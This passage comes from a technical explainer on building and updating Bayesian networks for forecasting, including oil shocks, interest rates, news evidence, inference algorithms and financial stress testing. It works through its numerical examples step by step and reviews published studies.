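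You also can't learn much from data about a node that nobody observes. Olesen and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients for the lung-disease network known as Asia, and gave their software only four facts about each, including whether the patient smoked and whether the patient was short of breath. The software learned correctly how often smokers were short of breath, but it overestimated how many of them had bronchitis and offset this by underestimating how often bronchitis causes breathlessness. Similarly, a network with a hidden node for "banks under strain" might forecast shares well even though its estimates for the banks were wrong.

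### Which past cases count

Counting past cases gives a reliable probability only if they resemble the next one. This is doubtful for oil shocks. Diego Känzig, James Stock and Luca Zanotti argue in *From importer to exporter* (2026), a paper for the Brookings Institution, that the United States suffers less from such shocks, and may even gain, now that it exports more oil than it imports. According to Brookings' *Why oil price spikes no longer guarantee a recession* (2026), share valuations also respond more favourably than they used to. A forecaster who gives the crash that followed the 1973 embargo full weight when estimating the risk to a US share index is probably overstating the danger.

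The same question arises with the 12 episodes of high inflation. Suppose five of them came before the central bank adopted an inflation target, and only one of those led to a rate rise. Of the seven later episodes, five did. Her estimate depends on what she does with the older five:

| Treatment of the five older episodes | Calculation | P(H \| I) |
|---|---|---|
| Full weight | 13 / 22 | 59% |
| Half weight | 12.5 / 19.5 | 64% |
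| Left out | 12 / 17 | 71% |

An inflation target changes how a central bank reacts to inflation, which is a good reason to leave those cases out. The result is so close to her original 70% that she keeps that number. She should decide which cases count before she sees how they turned out, or she will be tempted to exclude the ones that contradict her estimate.

Being too selective about past cases can also make forecasts worse. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) predicts stock returns from the 1,000 past price charts most similar to the current one. Weighting all 1,000 equally gave a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by its volatility) of 6.37. Using only the 200 most similar gave 6.00, and giving more weight to recent charts gave 5.98. With so many cases available, using more of them worked better than keeping only the closest matches. This may not hold for events with a dozen precedents,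 where one unsuitable case can shift the estimated probability by several percentage points.

### Discounting old cases

When relationships change gradually, there may be no obvious cutoff date for the records. A rolling window keeps only the cases from, say, the past 20 years. A smoother method multiplies all the old counts by a fading factor q, slightly below 1, each time a new case arrives. The total weight then never grows beyond about 1 / (1 − q) cases, which is 20 for q = 0.95.

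Olesen and colleagues tested fading on simulated patients whose probability of smoking slowly declined. Without fading, the estimate fell further behind the true value over time. With a maximum weight of 1,000 cases, the estimate followed the decline almost correctly, and with a maximum of 100 it fluctuated more around the true value.

Discounting old cases by age usually leaves forecasters of rare events with too little data. Suppose the five oil shocks happened 8, 24, 40, 56 and 72 years ago. If the forecaster discounts them by 5% a year, together they count as only 1.2 cases. For such events, she would do better to weight each case by how closely its circumstances match today's than by its age.

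### Dynamic network models

Dagum and colleagues let the data decide how much the past should count. Their example is a model of US car sales in Japan, with monthly nodes for the Japanese demand for American cars, their price, their supply and the health of the US car industry. The model makes two predictions of this month's supply (s). One, Q, uses current information: this month's demand (d) and industry health (h). The other, R, uses past information: last month's price (p) and supply. The final probability is a weighted average:

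P(sₜ) = α × Q(sₜ | dₜ, hₜ) + (1 − α) × R(sₜ | pₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

The model uses no past information when the weight α is 1, and no current information when it is 0. (The paper's formulas and worked example use α this way, though one sentence defines it the other way round.) Each month, the model sets α to the value that makes the last two months' observed supply most probable.

In the paper's numerical example, demand is high and supply low until month 3, when demand drops and supply rises. Current information had given the high supply in month 3 a probability of 60%, and past information 40%. For the low supply in month 2, the figures were 45% and 60%. The probability of both observations is therefore

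(0.40 + 0.20α) × (0.60 − 0.15α)

This is 0.24 when α is 0 and peaks at 0.27 when α is 1, so the model stops relying on the past. Over the next two months, α falls to 0.5 and then back to 0 as the new pattern becomes part of the past information. The forecast probability of high supply in the following month rises from 40% to 56%, then 73%, then 90%.

This design adjusts a single number, which can adapt within a month, while a full table needs many cases in every row. But two observations are a weak basis for choosing that number, α, which swings from one extreme to the other and back within three months. A follow-up paper, *Forecasting Sleep Apnea with Dynamic Network Models* (Dagum and Galper, 1993), instead uses all past forecast errors, giving older ones steadily less weight, and redefines α as the weight on the past. Dagum and Galper built a model from 27,000 readings of one patient's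 heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen, taken twice a second, and forecast the next 7,000. The forecasts followed heart rate and breathing closely but missed the lowest oxygen levels when the patient stopped breathing, because the model's bands were too wide in that range. The errors were therefore largest during the episodes that doctors would want to predict. The paper also does not compare the model with a simple rule such as repeating the last reading.

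Dagum and colleagues assume that the arrows stay the same and only the strength of each relationship changes. This assumption fails in their example of a cartel that fixes the price of an essential good, because the price no longer depends on demand. No choice of α can correct a model in which price still depends on demand.

They check the model using its forecast errors, the differences between each month's forecast and what happened. In a good model, these errors average zero and show no pattern over time. They should also follow a normal distribution, but that test doesn't work for yes-or-no events, where the error is 1 or 0 minus the forecast probability. Suppose the forecaster had used 59% for a rate rise after high inflation, and the bank then raised rates in five such episodes in a row. Every error would be +0.41. If 59% is right, the chance of five rises in a row is 7%. That is a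 good reason to look again at how much weight she gives the older episodes, though it doesn't prove a mistake.

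## Updating on news and computing the forecast

When news arrives, the forecaster leaves her tables as they are, enters the news as evidence and recalculates the probabilities of the other events.

### One report, step by step

Suppose a newspaper reports in February that the cost of insuring oil tankers has risen sharply. The forecaster adds a node T for this report, with the oil supply shock as its only parent. She thinks such a report has a 70% chance of appearing if there is a shock and a 10% chance if there is not, since insurers sometimes raise prices over threats that never disrupt supply.

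Bayes' rule is easiest to apply to odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, here 0.70 / 0.10, or 7. The prior probability of a shock is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 7 to 9:

P(S | T) = 7 / (7 + 9) = 0.438

The rest of the network follows from the existing tables. High inflation rises from 19.5% to 34.7% and a rate rise from 21.7% to 30.8%. The chance of a fall in shares rises from 13.2% to 22.9%:

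P(M | T) = 0.438 × 0.392 + 0.562 × 0.1028 = 0.229

How far a report should shift the odds of an oil shock depends only on the ratio between its chance of appearing after a shock and its chance of appearing otherwise. A report with chances of 7% and 1% has the same effect as any other with a 7-to-1 ratio. The forecaster therefore needs to estimate how often such news appears without a shock as well as how often it follows one.

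The absence of such a report is also evidence. If March ends without one and the output figures are not yet out, the likelihood ratio for a shock is 0.30 / 0.90, or one third. The chance of a shock falls to 3.6% and the forecast for shares falls to 11.3%. Upward and downward changes in a forecast cancel out on average, so a forecaster who expects next month's news to raise her forecast should raise it now.

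The network also works backwards, from effects to causes. Suppose she knows only that the index ended the year at least 20% down:

P(S | M) = 0.10 × 0.392 / 0.1317 = 0.298

The fall nearly triples the probability of an oil shock, from 10% to 29.8%, and doubles the probability of a rate rise, from 21.7% to 43.4%. The rate rise is still more likely because it was more likely to begin with.

### Counting the same news twice

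The next day a second newspaper runs the tanker story. If the forecaster enters it as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds of an oil shock by 7 again, to 49 to 9. This puts the oil shock at 84.5% and the fall in shares at 34.7%. A third newspaper, counted the same way, would take the shock to 97.4%. But if the second newspaper copied the first, she has learned nothing and should stay at 43.8% for the shock and 22.9% for the fall in shares.

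Treating reports that share a source as independent evidence is probably the most common error in updating on news. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which describes a network for judging whether AI systems are conscious, cites Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys another copy of the same paper to check it. Two newspapers that rely on one wire report provide more evidence than two copies of one paper, but less than two newspapers that did their own reporting.

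D'Ambrosio (2013), in *Process, Structure, and Modularity in Reasoning with Uncertainty*, a paper written in the late 1980s, works through a case proposed by Max Henrion. After the Chernobyl accident, several news outlets report that thousands may have died. One report puts the probability at 70%, and a second, treated as independent, raises it to 91%. Both then turn out to come from the same wire report, based on one unconfirmed telephone interview. D'Ambrosio's program had recorded independence as an assumption, so it could withdraw the assumption and return to 70% without rebuilding the model. A forecaster can do the same by noting the source of each piece of evidence.

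*Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* treats sources as independent if their reports do not affect one another. The forecaster can therefore ask whether the second newspaper would have run the story if the first had not. She should be just as careful with market prices. If oil jumps 5% an hour after the tanker story, traders may be reacting to that story rather than to separate information.

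One repair is to add a node for the shared source. Suppose a news agency puts out a report of soaring insurance with probability 85% if there is a shock and 10% if there is not. Each newspaper prints the story with probability 82% if the agency has reported it, and 2% otherwise. A single newspaper story then has the same 70% and 10% as before. For two stories, the likelihood ratio is

(0.85 × 0.82² + 0.15 × 0.02²) / (0.10 × 0.82² + 0.90 × 0.02²) = 8.5

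The second story raises the chance of a shock only from 43.8% to 48.4%, by making it more certain that the agency reported a rise. However many newspapers print the story, the chance of a shock cannot exceed 48.6%, which is the chance given the agency's report itself.

If she knows too little about the source to fill in these tables, she can reduce the weight of the evidence. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a formula for sources whose errors follow a normal distribution with a common variance. If each pair has correlation ρ, then k sources are worth

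k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With two newspapers and a correlation of 0.8, this gives 1.11. The forecaster raises the likelihood ratio to that power, and 7^1.11 is about 8.7.

| Treatment of the second report | Oil shock | Fall in shares |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored as a copy | 43.8% | 22.9% |
| Node for the shared source | 48.4% | 24.3% |
| Reduced weight, correlation 0.8 | 49.1% | 24.5% |
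| Entered as independent | 84.5% | 34.7% |

The formula is approximate for yes-or-no reports. Shao and colleagues calculated exact values for three agreeing reports from one source, each with a 65% chance of being right. The three were worth 3.0 independent reports when their errors were unrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6 and 1.0 when they were copies of one another. The formula gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the two middle cases, slightly too high.

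Counting every source only once can also be a mistake. When the three reports erred independently, telling two leading language models to do this made their answers less accurate, because it discarded real evidence.

### Evidence that is itself uncertain

So far the forecaster has been sure that the report appeared. Suppose instead that she has not seen it, but a colleague says he is 80% sure he did. Her updated forecast depends on what he means by 80%.

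He may mean that his memory is right four times out of five. He would then say this with probability 80% if the report had appeared and 20% if it had not, a likelihood ratio of 4. Pearl's method for such cases, virtual evidence, adds a node for the colleague's statement as a child of T and treats the statement as an ordinary observation:

P(statement | S) = 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62

P(statement | not S) = 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.26

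The likelihood ratio for the shock is 2.4, so its probability rises from 10% to 20.9%, and the forecast for shares rises to 16.3%.

Alternatively, the colleague may have already allowed for how rare such reports are and concluded that this one appeared with probability 80%. The forecaster then imposes his probability on T, using a rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed. Jeffrey's rule averages the results for the two possible cases:

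P(S) = 0.80 × 0.438 + 0.20 × 0.036 = 0.357

The chance of a shock is now 35.7%, and the chance of a fall in shares is 20.6%. Peng, Zhang and Pan (2010) show in *Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences* how to convert an imposed probability into a likelihood ratio by dividing each new probability by the old one. The network had given the report a 16% chance, so the ratio is (0.80 / 0.16) / (0.20 / 0.84), or 21. Imposing 80% treats the colleague's statement as more than five times as strong as the first reading does.

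Jeffrey's rule and virtual evidence differ more when the event is rarer. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (Jacobs, 2018) discusses a textbook question in which someone is 70% sure of having heard a burglar alarm. The prior chance of a burglary is 1%, and the alarm almost never rings without a cause. Jeffrey's rule gives a 69% chance of a burglary, and virtual evidence gives 2%. The 69% is right only if the listener's 70% already accounts for how rarely alarms ring. If the 70% means only that the sound resembled an alarm more than anything else, by 70 to 30, 2% is the better answer.

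Jacobs suggests using Jeffrey's rule to correct a belief after a surprise and Pearl's method to add information to it, though he admits that this guidance is vague. Forecasters will probably find it easier to ask whether the stated probability already includes the base rate. If so, they can impose that probability on the network, but if it measures only the strength of the evidence, they should enter a likelihood ratio. *Emergency Response Inference Mapping (ERIMap)* (2024), a method for updating a network on reports from an emergency, has separate procedures for observations that are certain, likelihood ratios and imposed probabilities.

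Imposing a new probability can change one that the forecaster imposed earlier. Suppose the forecaster reads a survey of economists and imposes 40% on high inflation, then reads a survey of bankers and imposes 20% on a rate rise. The second step lowers high inflation to 31%, so the network no longer matches the first survey. If the forecaster reversed the order, the network would not match the second. Peng and colleagues solve this by applying the probabilities in turn, repeatedly, until the network matches them all, which works if the probabilities are consistent with one another. Likelihood ratios avoid the problem because multiplication gives the same result in any order. The mathematician Carl Wagner argues that the order of updates causes no difficulty when people state what they learned as likelihood ratios instead of new probabilities.

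Even specialists disagree about how to combine several pieces of evidence. Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*, asked roughly a hundred colleagues in AI and statistics how to combine three test results for a disease that affects 5% of people. The test detects 90% of cases and is negative for 60% of healthy people. Two results were positive and one was negative. The 17 replies differed considerably, partly because the question didn't specify whether all three tests were of the same person. If they were, the likelihood ratios of 2.25, 2.25 and 1/6 multiply to 0.84, which lowers the probability of disease from 5% to 4.3%. Averaging the results of three separate updates, as Jeffrey's rule does here, would raise it to 7.3%.

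### Exact calculation

With 20 yes-or-no events, a laptop can list every combination of outcomes and add up the probabilities of the relevant ones. With 50, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, so software has to avoid listing them all.

Variable elimination does this by removing one node at a time. To forecast shares after the tanker report, the software first keeps only the entries that match the evidence, 0.70 with a shock and 0.10 without. It then takes three steps:

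1. It removes inflation by multiplying the two tables that mention it and adding over its two states. The result is the chance of a rate rise, 0.46 with a shock and 0.19 without.
2. It removes the rate rise in the same way, which leaves the chance of a fall in shares, 0.392 with a shock and 0.1028 without.
3. It removes the oil shock by multiplying the remaining numbers and adding:

P(M, T) = 0.10 × 0.70 × 0.392 + 0.90 × 0.10 × 0.1028 = 0.0367

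The same sum for no fall in shares gives 0.1233. Adding 0.0367 and 0.1233 gives 0.16, the probability of the report, and 0.0367 / 0.16 is the 22.9% found earlier.

The order in which the software removes nodes affects how much computation it needs. In the order above, no step involves more than three unobserved nodes, or eight combinations. If the software removed the oil shock first, it would have to combine tables that together cover all four nodes, or 16 combinations. In large networks, a bad order can exhaust a computer's memory. Finding the best order is NP-complete, according to Zhang and Poole's *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference*, but simple rules of thumb usually find a good one.

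Variable elimination handles one query at a time, but a forecaster following the news often wants every node updated at once. In a tree, software can do this by passing short tables of numbers, called messages, along the links in both directions. Each message summarizes the evidence on one side of a link. The running example is not a tree, because the oil shock affects shares both directly and through inflation and rates. Simple message passing would treat these two routes as independent and could count the same evidence twice.

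The junction tree algorithm avoids this by grouping nodes into clusters that do form a tree. It links any two parents of the same child, here the oil shock and the rate rise, and in larger graphs adds further links to break up long loops. The example then has two clusters, {S, I, H} and {S, H, M}, which share S and H. After the tanker report, the first cluster's message to the second has four numbers:

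| | Rate rise | No rate rise |
|---|---|---|
| Oil shock | 0.0322 | 0.0378 |
| No oil shock | 0.0171 | 0.0729 |

The software multiplies them by the four entries in the table for shares (50%, 30%, 20% and 8%), and the products add up to 0.0367, as before. A message in the other direction carries any evidence about shares back to inflation.

Zhang and Poole note that the junction tree gives the probabilities of all the nodes in about twice the time it takes to find those of one node. The junction tree suits news that arrives bit by bit, while variable elimination suits a single question. They also found that noisy-OR and similar rules can reduce the computation needed, as well as the number of judgments. On two medical networks of 364 and 421 nodes, their computer ran out of memory while building the junction tree's clusters. A version of variable elimination that used these rules answered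 almost all randomly generated questions with up to 20 observations.

### Sampling

When exact calculation takes too much computation, software can simulate the year many times. In each run it draws an oil shock with probability 10%, then draws inflation from the matching row, and so on. The fraction of runs in which shares fall estimates the probability of a fall.

The simplest sampling method for handling evidence, called logic sampling, discards every run that does not match the evidence. The tanker report alone rules out 84% of the runs. If the forecaster also learns that June inflation was low but the bank raised rates anyway, only about 1% of runs match all three observations, so 10,000 runs leave about 105. The exact chance of a fall in shares is 28.0%, but an estimate from 105 runs has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. The method discards more runs when the evidence is rarer,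 which is a problem because forecasters often most want to know what follows from rare events.

*Weighing and Integrating Evidence for Stochastic Simulation in Bayesian Networks* (Fung and Chang, 2013), a 1989 workshop paper reposted online, proposes a remedy now known as likelihood weighting. The software fixes the observed nodes at their known states, draws only the others, and weights each run by the probability of the evidence in that run. Here, a run with an oil shock has a weight of 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.028, and a run without one has a weight of 0.10 × 0.85 × 0.10 = 0.0085. All 10,000 runs now count, and the standard error falls to about 0.6 points.

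The method can still be slow. If the evidence has a probability of 0 in most runs and 1 in the rest, most runs get no weight and the method does no better than logic sampling. *Cutset Sampling with Likelihood Weighting* (2012) adds that estimates converge slowly when the evidence makes the probabilities very different from those used to draw the runs. For example, if each run has a 10% chance of including a shock but the evidence makes a shock almost certain, most runs will be a poor guide. Fung and Chang suggest reversing some arrows first so that the draws take account of the evidence. In one deliberately difficult network, this made the estimates converge about 100 times faster. More runs always help, but in their tests the error shrank only with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the error takes four times as many runs.

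Sampling also suits networks that mix events with continuous quantities. A run can draw inflation of 5.3% and use that figure directly in a formula for the chance of a rate rise, so inflation doesn't have to be divided into bands. *First-Order Context-Specific Likelihood Weighting in Hybrid Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2022) develops likelihood weighting for such mixed models.

### What the hardness results mean

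Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, like the search for the best-scoring graph. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating the probabilities to a guaranteed accuracy, for example by sampling, is also NP-hard. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* (2013) points out that even crude approximations can be intractable, but that these worst-case results do not make it pointless to look for faster methods.

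The amount of computation exact methods need depends mainly on the size of the largest cluster in the junction tree. In *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag measure this by the treewidth, which is one less than the size of the largest cluster when the tree is built to keep that cluster as small as possible. The running example has a treewidth of 2. Running time grows exponentially with treewidth but in proportion to the number of nodes, so a chain of 1,000 events can be computed quickly, while a single cluster of 30 yes-or-no events needs a table of more than a billion numbers. Kwisthout and colleagues also prove, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logic problems, that no general algorithm can be fast on networks with unlimited treewidth.

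Network builders therefore try to give each node few parents, because a node and its parents always end up in the same cluster, but this does not guarantee small clusters. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) found that random networks can lose their low treewidth while they still have few links. Extreme probabilities can make sampling slow. *Optimal Monte Carlo Estimation of Belief Network Inference* (2013) explains that if a table gives an event an exponentially small probability, likelihood weighting needs exponentially many runs before the event appears even once.

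A forecaster whose network has a few dozen events, each with two or three parents, will seldom reach these limits. If her software runs out of memory, she can drop nodes that don't affect the question, replace large tables with noisy-OR, or switch to sampling. If she uses sampling, she should repeat it with different random numbers and check that the answers agree.

### What to report

After the tanker report, the forecaster could publish only her new figure of 22.9%. Readers will get more use from it if she also says what it will become when the next figures arrive:

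| | Before the June inflation figure | If inflation is above 4% | If it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output figures show an oil shock | 39.2% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Output figures show no shock | 10.3% | 16.4% | 9.2% |

The tanker report left these six numbers unchanged but raised the chance of the first row from 10% to about 44%, so the forecast now depends largely on output figures due within weeks.

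She should also say which evidence moved the forecast. When there are several pieces, the apparent effect of each depends on the order in which she enters them. Suppose satellite images of idle oil terminals, obtained independently of the insurance story, have a likelihood ratio of 3. Together with the tanker report, they raise the chance of a shock to 70% and the forecast for shares to 30.5%. The tanker report adds 9.8 points if she enters it first and 13.0 if she enters it second. She can show each piece's effect more clearly by reporting what the forecast would be without it, which is 17.5% without the tanker report and 22.9% without the images.

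The report should also include the likelihood ratios, so that readers with a different prior can apply them. Someone who put the chance of an oil shock at 20% in January can multiply her odds of 0.25 by the tanker report's likelihood ratio of 7 to get odds of 1.75, or a probability of 63.6%. If she accepts the other tables, her forecast for shares is 28.7%.

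## Forecasting markets and financial events

In early 1990, planners at the American oil company Atlantic Richfield (ARCO) used a Bayesian network to forecast the price of oil for the rest of the year. After Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, they had to redraw the network. *ARCO1* (Abramson, 2013), a paper from about 1991 that went online much later, gives both sets of forecasts and the prices that followed.

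### The price of oil in 1990

The network contained about 140 equations, some of them conditional probabilities, and covered the eight quarters of 1989 and 1990. Its builders reasoned that over a few months, demand for oil depends on the season and hardly at all on the price, so the price depends mainly on how close producers are to full capacity. Only the Persian Gulf members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, had much spare capacity, so the forecast depended mainly on how much oil their governments would pump.

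The calculation began with world demand and subtracted the oil that producers outside the Gulf would supply, leaving the demand for Gulf oil. Adjusting this demand for politics gave Gulf production, and dividing production by capacity showed how tight the market was.

The political adjustment came from two nodes, each with five states. One described relations among the Gulf countries, from harmony to war, and the other how well they kept to OPEC's production quotas, from strict compliance to rampant cheating. The builders linked the two with conditional probabilities and judged how far each combination would push production above or below demand. Analysts usually leave politics out of a model and adjust its price forecast by hand afterwards.

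Software then simulated 100 scenarios for each quarter's price. That was enough to estimate the average to within about 40 cents, but not to estimate the chance of an extreme price, and Abramson concedes that 100 was too few. The forecast for the whole of 1990 was $21.14 a barrel. The table gives the quarterly forecasts, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Quarter of 1990 | Forecast in early 1990 | Forecast in July | Forecast after the invasion | Actual average |
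|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20.87 (2.9) | | | $21.70 |
| Second | $20.62 (3.3) | | | $17.76 |
| Third | $21.23 (4.1) | $19.18 (2.5) | $25 | $26.31 |
| Fourth | $21.84 (4.4) | $20.79 (4.4) | $29–31 | $31.91 |

The forecasts for the first half of the year were reasonable. The second-quarter forecast was $2.86 too high, less than one standard deviation. Using the first quarter's price as the forecast would have missed by $3.94, but two quarters are far too few to show that the network was better than this simple rule.

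In July, the team entered the actual figures for the first half. The third-quarter forecast fell by $2, and its standard deviation shrank from $4.10 to $2.50. The actual price was 2.9 standard deviations above the July forecast, compared with 1.2 above the original one. The new data had narrowed the forecast and moved it further from the actual price, because they contained no sign of an invasion.

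Abramson writes that the builders had not considered a boycott by oil consumers. They had included a state for war, but they expected quarrels in the Gulf to have the same effect as during the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, when the countries pumped too much and prices stayed low. The network therefore had the wrong direction for the effect of conflict on the price.

After the invasion, the team assumed that the boycott of Iraqi and Kuwaiti oil would hold until the end of the year and that every other producer would pump as much as it could. This fixed Gulf production at full capacity, so they deleted the political nodes. They also dropped the nodes for US oil taxes and for power plants that switch to oil when it is cheap. Because the network was in separate parts, they could make these changes quickly.

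The new forecasts deserve less credit than Abramson gives them when he calls them "remarkably accurate". The team drew the new network in late August and early September, when most of the third quarter was over and the price had already jumped. Only the fourth-quarter figure was a real forecast, and the actual price was 91 cents above the forecast range.

That forecast was also conditional on the boycott. The network gave no probability to a negotiated settlement that would bring the oil back. If the planners had given a settlement a 25% chance, with a price of $20, their overall forecast would have been 0.75 × $30 + 0.25 × $20, or $27.50. That forecast would have been further from the actual price but would have better reflected what they knew in September.

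### Giving a crisis a probability

Bankers would call the boycott case a stress scenario. A stress test estimates how much a bank or fund would lose in a particular crisis, but usually not how likely the crisis is. In *A Financially Justifiable and Practical Implementable Approach to Coherent Stress Testing*, Riccardo Rebonato, a finance professor and former bank risk analyst, argues that it should include at least a rough probability, accurate to the order of magnitude. A bank deciding how much capital to hold should treat a loss with a 1-in-20 chance very differently from one with a 1-in-2,000 chance.

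Historical records often cannot supply the probability of a financial event. In the summer of 2012, a break-up of the euro was quite plausible, but there were no data on such an event, and some relevant prices, such as the exchange rate of a new Greek drachma, did not exist. Rebonato recommends a Bayesian network for these cases because it keeps the forecaster's judgments consistent and lets senior managers without mathematical training question them.

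A network also shows what else is likely to change in a crisis. In a standard stress test, the analyst changes one or two prices and holds everything else fixed. In the running example, she would assume an oil shock without a rate rise, which gives shares a 30% chance of a fall. But an oil shock makes a rate rise more likely, and including this effect raises the chance to 39.2%. In *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk*, Cai, Haugh and Li (2026) simulated portfolios of options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, and found that standard tests could substantially understate the risk, even for portfolios that looked safe.

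Rebonato and Denev (2011), in *Coherent Asset Allocation and Diversification in the Presence of Stress Events*, go on to choose a portfolio. They start from the observation that assets which usually move independently often fall together in a crisis, just when an investor most needs them not to. They therefore separate normal times from crises:

1. They remove the most extreme days from the historical returns. Their software finds the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that contains all the data, deletes the furthest point and repeats. In their data on bonds, corporate credit, mortgages and shares, the correlations became much more stable after they had removed 3% to 5% of the points.
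2. They estimate the behaviour of returns in normal times from the remaining data.
3. They draw a network of possible crises and their effects on each kind of asset, and fill in its tables by judgment.
4. They combine the two sets of returns and choose the portfolio with the highest expected utility, a measure that gives extra weight to large losses.

The method deliberately ignores returns in past crises. Some physicists who study markets think that all crises share certain statistical patterns, which would make those extreme days the most useful data. Rebonato and Denev reply that crises are too rare for anyone to have shown this, and that market relationships depend on circumstances. In the mid-2000s, for example, investors expected the Federal Reserve to rescue share prices by cutting interest rates, but that link may have disappeared after 2007. Their case for relying on judgment is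 strongest when a coming crisis has no precedent. For an ordinary recession, a forecaster would probably do better to use past data as well.

The choice of portfolio can depend heavily on the probability of a crisis. Suppose a fund in the running example divides its money between cash, which earns nothing, and shares, which lose 35% in a year with a fall and gain 8% otherwise. (These figures are invented.) If it maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth, one of the two measures of utility that Rebonato and Denev use, and p is the probability of a fall, the best proportion to hold in shares is

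((1 − p) × 0.08 − p × 0.35) / (0.08 × 0.35)

At the January forecast of 13.2%, the fund should hold 83% in shares. If it accepts the colleague's 20% chance of an oil shock, the forecast rises to 16.1% and the proportion in shares drops to 39%. If the forecast is above 18.6%, shares lose money on average and the fund should hold none.

The forecaster cannot know p this precisely, because her estimate from 60 years of records had a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If p is 4.2 points higher than she thinks, the fund should hold 19% in shares, and if it is 4.2 points lower, the fund should borrow to buy more shares. A more cautious investor would hold fewer shares, but she too would sell her last ones when p reached 18.6%. Investors using this method should therefore calculate the portfolio for a range of crisis probabilities, and distrust any result that changes greatly within that range.

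A large bank's holdings may depend on 100,000 prices, but an analyst can judge only about ten shocks by hand. Rebonato sets the remaining prices to their expected values given those shocks, within limits that rule out price combinations offering traders a risk-free profit.

However, valuing options at expected prices can miss losses. Suppose that after a shock, an index has an even chance of staying level or falling 20%, and that a bank has sold insurance against falls of more than 15%. At the expected fall of 10%, the bank would pay nothing, but half the time it will have to pay. Cai and colleagues note more generally that the value of a portfolio with options at average prices can differ greatly from its average value.

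Cai and colleagues also propose a way to check stress tests. Severe crises are rare, but some scenario, usually a mild one, happens every day. So an analyst can go back one day, enter the market moves that followed and compare the predicted gain or loss with the actual one. One of their methods gives a range for each scenario and widens it whenever too many results fall outside it. Another estimates the range from past days that resemble both today's market and the scenario.

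Forecasters can rarely test a crisis network this way, because its scenarios seldom happen. But Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a range can be right on most days and still be wrong on the worst ones. Their methods also cannot learn about a euro break-up from records that do not contain one.

Other recent work extrapolates from history. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (Deo, 2026) uses the result that very large losses tend to happen in the least unlikely way. Its method stretches observed market moves into more extreme ones while preserving the relative plausibility of different kinds of crisis. It produced useful scenarios in two simulated financial systems, even where rival methods generated none. *Reverse Stress Testing for Multivariate Scenarios* (2026) keeps each scenario consistent with how risks have moved together in the past. Both approaches need less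 judgment than a network, but they could mislead in a crisis that changes how markets are related, the kind that worries Rebonato.

### Learning the network from market data

Gao, Mishra and Ramazzotti (2017), in *Causal Data Science for Financial Stress Testing*, argue that experts cannot judge every relationship, such as the one between two arbitrary stocks. Their software learns the arrows from data instead. Each node records whether a stock or a market factor went up or down. The software considers an arrow only if the cause comes before the effect and makes it more probable, a definition of causation from the philosopher Patrick Suppes. This rule excludes arrows between assets that tend to move in opposite directions, such as shares and a hedge against them, although such pairs matter a lot in a crisis.

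The researchers tested the method on simulated data in which the returns of ten stock portfolios depended on five market factors, so they knew which arrows the network should contain. With 5,000 days of data, about 49% of the arrows the method found were false, and it missed 33% of the true ones. Ordinary structure learning did worse, with 67% false and 81% missed. With 250 days, a smaller proportion of the arrows the new method found were false, but it missed two-thirds of the true ones. Real markets would probably be harder because their relationships change.

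To generate stress scenarios, Gao and colleagues simulated 1,000 outcomes and used a decision tree to find combinations of factors that led most stocks to fall. They then forced all five factors down and simulated 100 more outcomes. In 84 of these, at most one of the ten stocks rose. They note that their method does not give the probability of these scenarios. An analyst could calculate it from the learned network by multiplying the original table entries for the five forced factors, much as likelihood weighting does. But she should not trust the answer, because the network has so many wrong arrows.

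Banks have much less data on loan defaults. *Stress Testing Network Reconstruction via Graphical Causal Model* (Rojas and Dias, 2019) studies the default rate of one loan portfolio over 24 quarters, from 2009 to 2015, to find out which economic variables affect defaults directly. Rojas and Dias, who both have addresses at the bank Santander, ruled out arrows from the portfolio to the economy, since one bank's loans are too small to affect it, and used a statistical penalty to remove weak links.

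With 24 observations and many variables, the resulting graph shows at best possible links between the variables. The researchers also analysed the variables' levels rather than their changes, although they say that most of the variables drift over time like random walks. Two unrelated series that drift this way often look closely related, so some of the arrows may connect unrelated variables.

In *Standard and stressed value at risk forecasting using dynamic Bayesian networks*, Gross, Kruger and Toerien (2025) trained three networks on 41 economic and financial variables, retrained them as time passed, and made 7,286 daily forecasts of value at risk for the S&P 500 from 1991 to 2020. Value at risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, in this test 1% of the time. The networks did about as well as the simplest common method, which estimates the risk directly from the past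 five years of returns. The most accurate method was EGARCH, a standard formula that adjusts its estimate of volatility after each day's return.

This design could hardly have shown a benefit from the networks, because the researchers added each network's single prediction of the next day's return to more than a thousand historical returns before calculating the risk. *Extending the application of dynamic Bayesian networks in calculating market risk* (2025), a companion study of the average loss on the worst days, gives this as the main reason for its own minimal improvement. It would be better to use a network to forecast the whole range of possible returns for the next day, including the chance of a very large loss.

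The count of failures, or days when losses exceeded the forecast, was also uninformative. The researchers compared one-day losses with thresholds for ten-day losses, which are about three times as large, so almost any method would have had few failures. Each network had only three in 7,286 days, whereas a correct 1% threshold should have about 73.

*A Novel approach to portfolio construction* (2026) also learns a graph, but it allows two-headed arrows between variables that help explain each other, so the graph is related to a Bayesian network but isn't one.

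### Bankruptcies and bad loans

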